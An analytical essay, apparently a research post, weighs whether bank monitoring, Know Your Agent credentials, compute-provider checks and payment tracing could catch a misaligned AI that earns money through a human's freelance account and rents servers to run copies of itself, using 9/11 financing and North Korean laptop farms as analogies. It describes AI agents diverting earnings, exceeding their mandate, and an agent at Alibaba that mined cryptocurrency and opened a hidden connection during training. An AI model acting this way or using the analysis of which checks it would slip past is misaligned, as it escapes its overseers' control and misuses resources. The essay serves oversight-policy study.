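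*The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, an appendix to the 9/11 Commission's monograph, reports that the hijackers received about $130,000 by transfer from the United Arab Emirates and Germany. They also brought in cash and traveler's checks, and some had cards linked to foreign accounts. They spent the money on flying lessons, rent, food, cars and travel. All of them opened their accounts in their own names and showed passports or other identity documents. The Commission's staff found no evidence for later press reports that they had used false Social Security numbers. In some cases, a bank employee had typed a date of birth or a visa number into the empty Social Security number box to complete the form.

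The hijackers were not financial experts. A teller in Florida spent about an hour explaining wire transfers to two of the leaders, Mohamed Atta and Marwan al-Shehhi. In September 2000 a helper in Dubai sent the pair $70,000 in a single transfer. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who was directing the plot, was displeased because he thought such a large sum would alert the security services. The helper wasn't worried, because he worked for a computer wholesaler and knew that Dubai's computer companies often sent that much. The transfer caused no trouble.

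A bank came closest to noticing something in June 2001, when Shehhi tried to cash a $2,180 check at a SunTrust branch. His documents showed different addresses, and the staff thought his signature didn't match the one on file. The manager refused the check and warned other branches to watch the account for fraud. SunTrust never considered telling the government, because it had no evidence he had done anything illegal.

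No bank filed a suspicious activity report on any of the 19 men before the attacks, and the Commission's staff concluded that none should have, even in hindsight. That conclusion is slightly open to dispute, because a bank must also report payments that don't fit the customer, and $70,000 is a lot for two students whose account was about two months old. But flight training is expensive, and their flight school banked at SunTrust and sent its students there. If an analyst had called to ask about the transfer, the two men could have given a true but incomplete explanation.

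A small part of the money was the hijackers' own pay. The UAE's armed forces were sponsoring Shehhi's studies in Germany and kept paying him until December 2000, and about $10,000 from his account went to the plot. Another hijacker, Nawaf al-Hazmi, worked part-time at a gas station for about a month at $6 an hour. Neither man's pay came from crime, so a control that looks for money with a criminal origin would not have caught it.

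After the attacks, the FBI searched the hijackers' accounts for features that might identify the next group. The men had visited banks together, listed their occupation as student, spent heavily on flight schools and airfares, and received transfers from the UAE. The 9/11 Commission's staff thought this profile might catch another plot exactly like the first, but expected the next one to look different. The New York Clearinghouse, a consortium of the biggest banks, spent two years working with government investigators on a general financial profile of terrorist operatives and concluded that it could not be done.

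### What the records could do once there was a name

The same accounts would have been very useful to anyone who already knew whom to look for. By August 2001 the US government had reason to believe that al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar were al Qaeda operatives inside the country. Both men had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks and used them until 10 September, sometimes to pay for hotel rooms. On 27 August al-Hazmi used his debit card to buy seats on Flight 77 for himself and his brother.

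If the FBI had seen those records in time, it could have found the two men and the other three Flight 77 hijackers, because al-Hazmi had bought one of the three a ticket and listed the same address as the other two on bank forms. The staff thought the FBI might then have found the rest of the group and perhaps disrupted the plot.

In practice, an agent in 2001 would have had to guess which of thousands of banks to ask, then wait while the bank searched its files and printed copies. This process has changed most. Since 2003, federal rules have specified what identifying information a bank must collect from a new customer. After the attacks, FinCEN also began nationwide account searches, and the FBI built a list of people at financial firms whom it could reach at any hour. In one terrorism case, agents had found two accounts by the usual methods, and a nationwide search found 19 more. The founder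 of the FBI's terrorist-financing section told the Commission's staff that his people would now find al-Mihdhar "in a heartbeat". He was praising his own unit, but such searches have since become routine.

It is less clear that banks have become better at noticing such customers unprompted. Modern monitoring software might well flag a $70,000 transfer to two students, but the students could still give their explanation. Bank filings still appear much less often in the FBI's terrorism investigations than in its financial ones.

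The Commission's staff nevertheless wanted banks to keep monitoring for terrorist financing. They thought that monitoring stopped terrorist groups from collecting money openly and forced supporters to work in secret, which cost more and was riskier. They called the deterrent value significant but admitted that nobody could measure it. The argument applies much better to fund-raising than to a small group living on its savings. Such controls would probably discourage an AI from stealing or using money mules, and so make ordinary work look more attractive.

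### Real wages under other people's names

The hijackers mostly spent money that somebody had given them. North Korea's remote workers earn theirs, which makes them the closer precedent.

A North Korean programmer in China or Russia applies for a remote job in the United States while posing as an American. The name usually belongs to a real person. Fortune (2026) describes some identities taken from background-check databases without the owners' knowledge and others that people rented out willingly. The employer ships a laptop to a US address, where a facilitator keeps it running so that the programmer appears to be working there. A house full of these laptops is called a laptop farm. The facilitator takes a cut of the salary, and the rest goes abroad. The North Korean government keeps an estimated 85–90% of the revenue, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators,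 Broadening Recruitment* (2026).

Besides looking after laptops, some facilitators appear on camera in job interviews or take drug tests in the programmer's place. Facilitators are not always easy to distinguish from victims. Investigators told Fortune that some helpers did not know what they were part of, and that others later claimed to be victims of identity theft.

Lately, some of the programmers have also started hiring people. The FBI reports that they get a job and then pay freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India or Nigeria, a fraction of the salary to do it. Those freelancers may well not know who they are really working for.

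Official estimates of how much money North Korea's remote workers bring in vary widely. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, from March 2026, gives nearly $800 million for 2024. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) repeats $800 million as an annual figure. But an undated Fortune article cites an FBI estimate of hundreds of millions to $1 billion over five years. The agencies may be counting different things, or the business may have grown very quickly.

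The FBI says there are thousands of workers. A single worker can earn up to $300,000 a year, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, so $800 million would take at least 2,700 workers, or 8,000 if they averaged $100,000. Their employers include hundreds of Fortune 500 companies. In July 2026 the FBI caught a North Korean working remotely for the US federal government, according to the South Korean news report *북한인인 줄도 몰랐다"⋯美 연방정부까지 뚫은 北 IT 인력* (설, 2026).

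### Prosecutors go after the helpers

US courts can't reach most of the programmers, so prosecutors have concentrated on the people who help them. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced actions in 16 states that included seizing 29 financial accounts and about 200 computers. A month later a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, who had run a laptop farm from her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. She had helped North Koreans get 309 jobs, using the stolen identities of nearly 70 Americans, according to Fortune (2025).

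The Justice Department announced that five more facilitators in the United States and Ukraine pleaded guilty that November. One of them, Oleksandr Didenko, had sold stolen identities that North Koreans used to get work at 40 companies. He received five years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

Courts sentenced another group in 2026, starting with three facilitators in Georgia in March. In April, Kejia Wang got nine years and Zhenxing Wang nearly eight for a scheme that Kejia Wang managed from New Jersey. Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, who ran separate laptop farms, got 18 months each. CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* puts the two farms' combined revenue at $1.2 million, from almost 70 companies. Fortune (2026) reports that at least nine Americans went to prison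 over such schemes between the start of 2025 and May 2026.

In the biggest raids, in September, agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Greig (2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*) could not establish whether the raids were connected to an indictment of 14 people that prosecutors unsealed in October.

Sanctions reach some of the people abroad. In March the Treasury listed six people and two companies, including facilitators in Vietnam, Laos and Spain. In October it added ten people and one organisation. One of the ten, a Russian, had converted more than $3 million for North Korean officials since January 2025, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026). Australia and the European Union also imposed sanctions on North Korea in October, according to The Korea Times' *US sanctions N. Korean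 network accused of defrauding businesses* (2026).

### What gave them away

The most useful fact for the argument about AI would be what first exposed each case, but officials disclose that less than anything else about the cases.

| Case | How long it ran | Size | What first exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 hijackers' US accounts | Nearly two years | About $300,000 | The attacks |
| Chapman | Until agents searched her home in 2023 | 309 jobs, $17.1 million | Unclear |
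| The Wangs | About 2021 to October 2024 | More than 100 companies, over $5 million | Not disclosed |
| October 2026 indictment (allegations) | 2019 to 2025 | More than 70 companies, about $3 million | Not disclosed |
| Defense contractor | 2025 | Almost 100 applications, few successes | Unclear |

The defense contractor, a 62-year-old man, pleaded guilty in October 2026. He had let others apply for jobs using his name and top secret clearance (Kapko, 2026, *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*).

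Banks may have noticed something even where the last column has gaps. The law keeps suspicious activity reports confidential, so a press release would be unlikely to mention that a bank's report had started an investigation. Prosecutors also have good reason not to reveal how they caught a group, because future groups could use that information.

Indirect evidence suggests that it is mainly employers and their security firms that detect North Korean remote workers. The FBI says the North Koreans are turning to facilitators because companies have become better at detecting them and the police have disrupted their operations. The security company CrowdStrike found 45 of these operations inside its customers' networks in March 2026, up from 33 in March 2025, though better detection could account for some of the rise. CrowdStrike also helped with the October case, according to *DOJ charges 14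 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026).

Banks and platforms also seem to notice something. According to the FBI, the workers go through bank accounts, street addresses and social media profiles unusually fast, partly because their accounts get banned. A closed account delays a worker until he opens or borrows another, which fits the earlier suggestion that controls are better at slowing a determined user than at exposing one.

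Banks should have been able to detect the Wang scheme easily. The two men set up shell companies with no staff and no business, and the companies' accounts took in millions of dollars from US employers and sent much of it abroad. Transaction monitoring is meant to find such accounts, yet the scheme lasted about three years. The public record doesn't show whether a bank reported it early without effect or nobody noticed. Most of the money was gone by the time the government seized 29 accounts, which held only tens of thousands of dollars, probably less than 2% of the $5 million.

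The October indictment suggests that tax records can be slow to expose a borrowed name. Prosecutors allege that the group filed false employment records with the tax, Social Security and homeland security authorities in the names of more than 25 victims. Some of those victims presumably had wages on their records that they had never earned, yet the scheme ran for about six years. A victim's complaint may eventually have ended it.

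The FBI tells companies that much of what these workers do is also common in legitimate remote work, and that harmless-looking details become suggestive only in combination. It also warns that aggressive screening has an unusually high risk of false alarms, which could lead to real applicants and employees losing jobs. These workers lie about their name, country and employer, so an AI agent working openly through the translator's profile would give a company even fewer signs to detect.

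### How far the comparison holds

Much of the North Korean scheme would carry over to an AI that hid behind a human name. In both cases, somebody pays a regular sum for real work that the named person doesn't do. Chapman's 309 jobs brought in about $55,000 each on average, close to the $60,000 freelance account that would not interest most banks.

The scheme also shows that people will help for a small share of the earnings. Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850, according to Fortune (2025), which is about 1% of what the jobs paid. The Wangs and four other facilitators received nearly $700,000 between them, or about 14% of the pay in their case. One reason these facilitators didn't get more, despite having plenty of leverage, may be that the workers have threatened helpers with violence to keep them involved, as the FBI reports. The workers also look for people who are short of money.

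A lone AI has no obvious counterpart to the state behind the scheme. North Korea can train thousands of programmers, replace a facilitator who goes to prison and carry on through years of arrests. CrowdStrike expected the Texas raids to have only a limited and mostly local effect. An AI starting with one account could lose everything if the bank closed that account. But a hostile state also attracts a lot of attention. The FBI and its foreign partners are looking for North Korean workers, and the State Department offers up to $5 million for information, while there is no such reward for information about an AI running a translation business.

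Sanctions make an even bigger difference. American companies can't legally pay a North Korean worker, however good his work is, so he has to lie to the employer, the bank and often the facilitator, and each lie could expose him. No similar law forbids paying for work done by an AI agent. An agent that works for its owner with her clients' knowledge doesn't have to lie until it diverts the money, so most of the clues that expose North Koreans would never exist.

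A salaried job also gives the employer far more to check than a freelance project does. The company interviews the applicant, inspects documents, ships a computer and expects the employee at meetings. One of the groups the Treasury listed in March 2026 worked freelance from a town in Laos, and it probably resembles an AI's business more closely than the salaried workers do. Its leader arranged several dozen payments with one associate, totalling a little over $70,000. If there were about 35, they averaged roughly $2,000, an ordinary amount for a small contractor. The Treasury found the leader but didn't explain how in its announcement.

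Having a body makes some checks harder to pass and others easier. A North Korean programmer needs the laptops, the spare rooms and many of the helpers to hide where he lives. An AI that rents a server in Virginia has no foreign address to hide. But the programmer can join a video call with his own face, or a disguised one, and the hijackers could show a teller genuine passports in person. An AI would need a forgery or a person to do the same. The hijackers' accounts show how little an identity check achieves when the customer is who he claims to be, so they are a good comparison for the translator's account but a poor one for an AI trying to open its own.

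The method that could have found al-Hazmi would also be harder to use against an AI. The government had his name from intelligence work and could have located him through bank records. There is no watchlist of misaligned AIs, and the account would be in the name of the translator, who has done nothing wrong. A search could start only after somebody learned, from the AI's developer or the translator herself, that her agent was the problem.

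### The schemes that nobody has found

The table includes only North Korean schemes that failed from the workers' point of view, because schemes that are still succeeding don't appear in court. It can therefore give a badly distorted picture of how often such schemes succeed.

Suppose 100 schemes begin at the same time. Fifty are careless, with a 50% chance of discovery each year, and fifty are careful, with a 5% chance. After three years, investigators would have found about 44 of the careless schemes and seven of the careful ones. Anyone studying only those 51 cases would conclude that six in seven schemes are careless, even though about 43 of the 49 still running would be careful. The percentages are invented, but known cases overrepresent whichever schemes are easier to find.

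The known North Korean cases do have some conspicuous features. Chapman kept 90 laptops in her home. Workers in the Wang scheme took files from a defense contractor, and the FBI describes others who extorted their employers after losing their jobs. An AI that did its work and left its clients' data alone would be more like the cases nobody has found.

The court cases are clearly a small and unusual sample. Chapman, the Wangs, Knoot, Prince and the October defendants account for about $26 million between them over several years, or around 3% of the Treasury's estimate for 2024 alone. That figure understates detection, because prosecutors charge only what they can prove, many employers presumably fire a suspicious worker without going to court, and officials know enough about the other 97% to estimate it.

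The running times in the table have the same problem. Those schemes ran for three and six years before somebody stopped them, and the ones still running may last longer. The table also leaves out quick failures. An applicant who gives himself away in the first interview doesn't become a federal case, so employers may well stop more of these schemes at the start than the prosecutions suggest.

The 9/11 case probably makes bank records look less useful against terrorism than they are now, whereas the North Korean prosecutions may make hidden workers look easier to catch than they are. The hijackers' bank accounts are well known because their plot succeeded. The Commission's staff wrote that fast financial tracking had since helped the FBI find terrorist operatives in a foreign country and prevent attacks there on several occasions, but few people have heard of those cases.

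## Whether to watch the earning, the holding or the spending of money

Employers and their security firms seem to have caught most of the North Korean workers who were found, without much visible help from banks. That fits a third view of financial controls, that looking for odd payments examines the wrong stage of a plan. Money is of no use to an AI until the AI spends it, and what it buys may reveal more about the plan than its earnings did.

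The translator's agent in Ohio earns its extra $1,500 a month from publishers who wanted translations, and thousands of other people earn money the same way. If the agent then spends $730 of that to run a copy of itself all month at a dollar an hour, it is doing something very few freelance translators do.

Different people can see each stage of such a plan:

| Stage | What might set a misaligned AI apart | Who could see it | What screening would cost honest people |
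|---|---|---|---|
| Earning | A lie about who is doing the work | Clients and the freelance platform | Lost jobs for people who use AI, or who seem to |
| Holding | Nobody who knows about the money and answers for it | The bank, the card network and the named owner | Registering each agent, and some loss of privacy |
| Spending | Compute that the named customer did not order or cannot explain | The firm that rents it out, and sometimes the model's developer | Identity checks and questions for small firms, students and researchers |

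### Earning: making AI workers say what they are

A client can't tell from a good translation what the translator wants. At the earning stage, a lie about who did the work is about the only thing that might distinguish a misaligned AI from an honest freelancer, so the obvious rule to try is a duty to disclose who did it.

Some laws already contain a disclosure duty. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from passing off a bot as human online to encourage a sale. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems so that people dealing directly with one know it is an AI.

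Neither law fits the translator's agent very well. California's applies to the person who uses the bot, so it has the same gap that Krook found in criminal law. If the agent hides that it is an AI on its own initiative, no human meant to deceive anyone. The European duty concerns conversations with an AI, so it doesn't cover a freelancer who gets AI to do the work but writes her own emails to the client. Even if a developer builds in a disclosure, a misaligned AI may not make it.

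A freelance platform could go further and ban AI workers in its terms of service. The ban would be hard to enforce because so many freelancers now use AI for part of a job. Staff would have to decide how much help makes a person's work count as an AI's, and anyone near the line would have good reason to hide their use of AI. Most of the accounts hiding it would then belong to ordinary people who need the work, which is the base-rate problem again. If the platform used detection software, people whose prose merely looks machine-made could lose their accounts and years of reviews.

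Requiring a label would do less damage, but it relies on the account holder to be honest, and RentAHuman's labels did little to distinguish people from software.

Even a truthful label doesn't show what an agent intends. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* mentions an agent that decided, without prompting, to find a job. Dan Botero, head of engineering at the AI integration company Anon, had built it. Nothing suggests that it meant any harm. But if it had applied under a truthful label, the client would have seen the same application as from an agent whose owner had sent it to find work, and only Botero was in a position to know that nobody had sent this one.

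Disclosure rules are probably more useful after something has gone wrong than as a warning, because they depend on the AI telling the truth. A platform that requires a label can close an account over a false one without proving a crime, and a client who insisted on the label has a better claim that the lie was material.

### Holding: Know Your Agent

Once the money is in an account, a bank could ask whether any person knows about it and is responsible for it. "Know Your Agent" proposals would extend customer checks to software that acts for the customer. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a human or an institution remains legally responsible even when an agent makes the purchase. Other parties therefore need to know who authorised a payment, what the agent was allowed to do, whom it chose to pay and whether the service was delivered, with enough evidence to reconstruct the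 transaction later.

In practice, the translator would pass her bank's identity check as usual and then register her agent. The agent would get a digital credential linked to her, with a spending limit of, say, $50 a month. Whenever it tried to pay, the card network would check that the credential was genuine and the amount was within the limit. She could cancel the credential at any time. According to *SoK*, ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, also includes identity verification, spending limits and a way to revoke the agent's authority.

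The limit may be the most valuable part. At a dollar an hour, $50 pays for 50 of the roughly 730 hours in a month. An agent that wanted to keep a copy of itself running would have to ask her to raise the limit or find another way to access the money, and either could expose it.

Payment firms have taken up the idea quickly. In June, PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) reported that the means of verifying agents and their authority had not kept pace with interest in agents. By mid-September, Visa and Mastercard had both released products for managing the risks of AI agents, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026).

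The two card networks also announced a Know Your Agent framework with the payment company Ant International on 10 September. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) explains that the framework should let card networks, digital wallets, agent platforms and online marketplaces recognise trusted agents across each other's systems. Each firm would keep its own approval and risk checks. The framework builds on the companies' existing protocols, such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol.

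*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports more trials in November by Visa, the business-payment firms BILL and Billtrust, and J.P. Morgan's blockchain business, Kinexys. *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Visa also launched a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, which verifies an agent through its payment credentials.

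Regulators have done much less. No financial regulator seems to require banks to know which of their accounts an agent operates. The Monetary Authority of Singapore seems to have come closest, but it has only convened BuildFin.ai, a platform through which Visa, Mastercard and Ant are working together.

The companies are also trying to solve a different problem, which is getting shops to accept agents that customers have sent. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes the goal as simplifying agents' payments while keeping robust guardrails. A credential would show that the agent belongs to the translator, but not what the agent is planning. Because the networks still have to take payments from people, an agent with no credential may look like a person with a card. To catch such agents, the networks would have to test whether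 ordinary customers are human, which would annoy many of them.

A Know Your Agent rule could do more about accounts that nobody is watching. Suppose a credential expired every six months unless the owner renewed it in person or with a live face check. An agent whose owner had lost interest or died would lose access to its money within six months, however normal its payments looked. The translator would spend a few minutes on this twice a year. The rule would be harder on people without standard documents and on small developers who run many agents, and the card networks would build up a detailed record of what everyone's software buys. An owner could also renew without reading her statements, which would leave the account unwatched.

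### Spending: customer checks on compute

An AI running outside its developer's control would need computers that somebody owns, so several researchers have proposed that firms renting out compute check their customers as banks do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes that providers verify the identity of anybody who wants a large amount of compute, along with a company's real owners, key staff and stated use for the compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that providers also keep usage records, which regulators would inspect, report suspicious activity and refuse unverified customers who want more than a set amount of compute.

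Providers can measure how much each customer uses from records they mostly have already. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the calculation:

compute used = peak speed of one chip × share of that speed in use × seconds running × number of chips

A server with eight chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of its peak, would perform about 10²³ operations in a year. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. The server would take about a thousand years to reach it.

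So a threshold that makes sense for training a giant model would miss an AI that runs one copy of itself. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that customer checks are harder for inference, which means running an already trained model, than for training. Training customers are large, identifiable and commit to long jobs, while inference providers handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software. An AI that only needs to keep running would use inference, so it would be among the customers that are harder to check.

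Lower thresholds would help, but each provider sees only its own customers, much as each bank does, so a customer who splits the work among several providers could stay under the limit at all of them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests that providers share information. Another proposal, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes from Egan and Heim, is for a provider to count chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the threshold, which it could do without looking at the customer's data or code.

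The United States has no general rule of this kind. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud firms to verify the identity of foreign customers. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted. The proposed rule would not have covered the translator, because she is American.

The rule that did take effect, on 19 November 2026, is about China. According to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026), it is meant to prevent companies from getting around limits on chip exports by using the same chips remotely in another country. Under the rule, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre providing "significant"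 compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points on an official measure of processing performance, equal to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The eight-chip server would use about 1% of that.

The rule applies to data centres worldwide, so operators outside the United States will also have to find out who owns their customers. Some Chinese data centres have a stricter duty. Under licence conditions in the Federal Register, a Chinese buyer of certain approved chips must run "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Nvidia has also started asking smaller cloud firms for lists of their customers before it allocates chips to them, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal,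 2026), which cites a report from The Information.

These rules should leave better records of who rents compute in bulk. But they all depend on which company or country the customer belongs to, and none applies to an American who rents one server, whatever is running on it.

Extending the checks to small customers would be difficult. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites criticism that identity checks by cloud firms are incompatible with privacy rules, and expresses doubt that monitoring what customers do would be legally or commercially viable at the scale required. It also questions whether watching for unusual amounts of inference would work, since misuse may not require enough inference to stand out.

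An identity check alone wouldn't stop the translator's agent, because she would pass it. Asking what the server is for might do more. If the rental firm wrote to ask why a translator needs a server, and the message reached her instead of the agent, she would learn that she was renting one and could stop the agent. This is one of the few checks in which an honest account holder is an advantage. Students and hobbyists would get the same question and might resent it, but they could answer in a sentence.

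### Ngo, Wijk and Greenblatt on stopping the purchase

In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) warned that an AI able to pay for its own servers and copy itself might become impossible to remove. In a forum discussion of the piece, three researchers disagreed about how well compute checks could work.

In *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, Ngo argues that the more work such AIs do, the easier they are to detect and shut down. If they made money from crime and then bought compute legitimately, he thinks the crimes would be hard to stop, but "the 'paying for compute' part is relatively easy to stop".

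Hjalmar Wijk doubted the world could shut such AIs down completely. Large numbers of untracked chips were already in circulation, and many sellers and rental firms asked customers for very little. If some countries tightened their rules, others might loosen theirs, perhaps to attract AI talent frustrated by the stricter regimes. Ryan Greenblatt wasn't sure whether an AI would buy its compute or steal it, but he thought even legitimate purchases would be hard to restrict, because the controls would have to cover rentals of single eight-chip servers. Another participant in the thread had rented three such servers the week before without any identity check.

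Greenblatt guessed that a very large model might need eight to twelve of those servers, or 64 to 96 chips. Even 96 H100s would come to only about 13% of the November threshold in the current US rule. But at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, 64 chips would cost about $1.1 million a year, as much as 19 freelance accounts earning $60,000 each would bring in. An AI working as a single ordinary freelancer couldn't pay for that much hardware, but it could easily pay for the dollar-an-hour model.

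The two sides partly agree. Wijk accepts that the world could limit how large such an operation grew, and would be surprised if it could compete with companies that have far more chips. Ngo's case is strongest for an AI that is trying to grow. But a tripwire has to work on the first small purchase, and on small purchases Wijk and Greenblatt seem to be right, at least under the rules of late 2026. Ngo's contrast also assumes that the money comes from crime. If the AI earns it by translating, there is no crime to stop, and the purchase is the first point at which a check could help.

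### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

An AI can also take computing power without buying it, as one did at Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team affiliated with the company trained a model called ROME to do programming tasks with tools. During training, the model used some of the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency, earning digital coins by doing calculations for a blockchain. Nobody had asked it to, and the tasks didn't require it. It also opened a hidden connection from one of the company's cloud servers to an outside computer.

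Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations coming from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs, so they compared the times with their training records. The suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the researchers found in its logs that it had started the actions that caused the traffic.

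The paper doesn't mention a payment record, and one probably couldn't have helped. The agent was using chips that the team had already paid for, and any coins it earned would have gone to a digital wallet, not a bank. The mining did raise the team's costs, so somebody reading the bills might eventually have asked why, but the firewall detected the activity much sooner.

The incident is good evidence that watching compute can reveal an agent doing something its developers didn't intend. It's weaker evidence that watching compute would reveal an agent with a plan, because the paper calls the behaviour a side effect of training and doesn't report that the agent wanted the coins for anything. The Axios headline describes the agent as freeing itself, which goes further than the paper, since a connection to an outside computer is not an escape.

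The agent was also running on Alibaba's own machines, which the company's firewall monitored for misuse. The researchers had both the firewall's alerts and the training logs that explained them, yet they did not suspect the agent at first. An outside firm with only the alerts might never have suspected it. The mining stood out because it had no place in a training run. If an agent rented a server with its own earnings and simply ran a model on it, the rental firm would see a paying customer using the server as intended.

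### Tracing an AI that somebody already suspects

The researchers at Alibaba started with an alert and traced it back to the agent. Financial records could help investigators do the same across many companies, which may be the best argument for using those records.

Suppose a company notices an unknown agent probing its network. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace such an agent to its owner through the vendor that hosts its model. Most capable agents use a vendor-hosted model, and the vendor logs each request against a customer account. Malicious users use hosted models too. The paper's example is a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets.

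Once the vendor had identified the account, investigators could use payment records to trace it to a card and then to the translator. Her statements would show which marketplaces and rental firms her agent had been paying. The marketplace could then identify the workers the agent had hired, and the rental firm could preserve the server before anyone wiped it. A FinCEN search could find other accounts in her name. US banks must keep most of the relevant records for five years, so even payments that looked normal at the time would still be on record.

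The tracing method in *Who Owns This Agent?* doesn't cover agents that run a model entirely on equipment their operator controls, because no vendor logs the requests. Payments matter more in those cases. If the equipment is a rented server, the rental bill may be the only thing that connects it to a name. The bill would be much less useful for tracing if the agent paid in cryptocurrency, or if the name was used without its owner's consent.

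Tracing also burdens honest people much less than screening does, because investigators look only at accounts connected with something that has already gone wrong. The translator would still be the first person the police reached, and she might need her agent's logs to show that she hadn't given the orders.

The objection is that none of this gives early warning, because the records would help only after a firewall, a worker, a client or the model's developer had raised the alarm. Even the 9/11 hijackers' bank records would have been useful only because intelligence work had already supplied two of their names.

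How much that matters depends on what raises the alarm. Suppose an agent starts earning in January, rents a server in March and does something that people notice in June. Investigators might then use the payment records to find the server within days, but nobody would have questioned the previous five months of ordinary-looking payments. If the June event was a rehearsal or a clumsy first attempt, finding the server that quickly could be enough to stop the rest of the plan. If it was the harm itself, the records would mainly help to explain how it happened.
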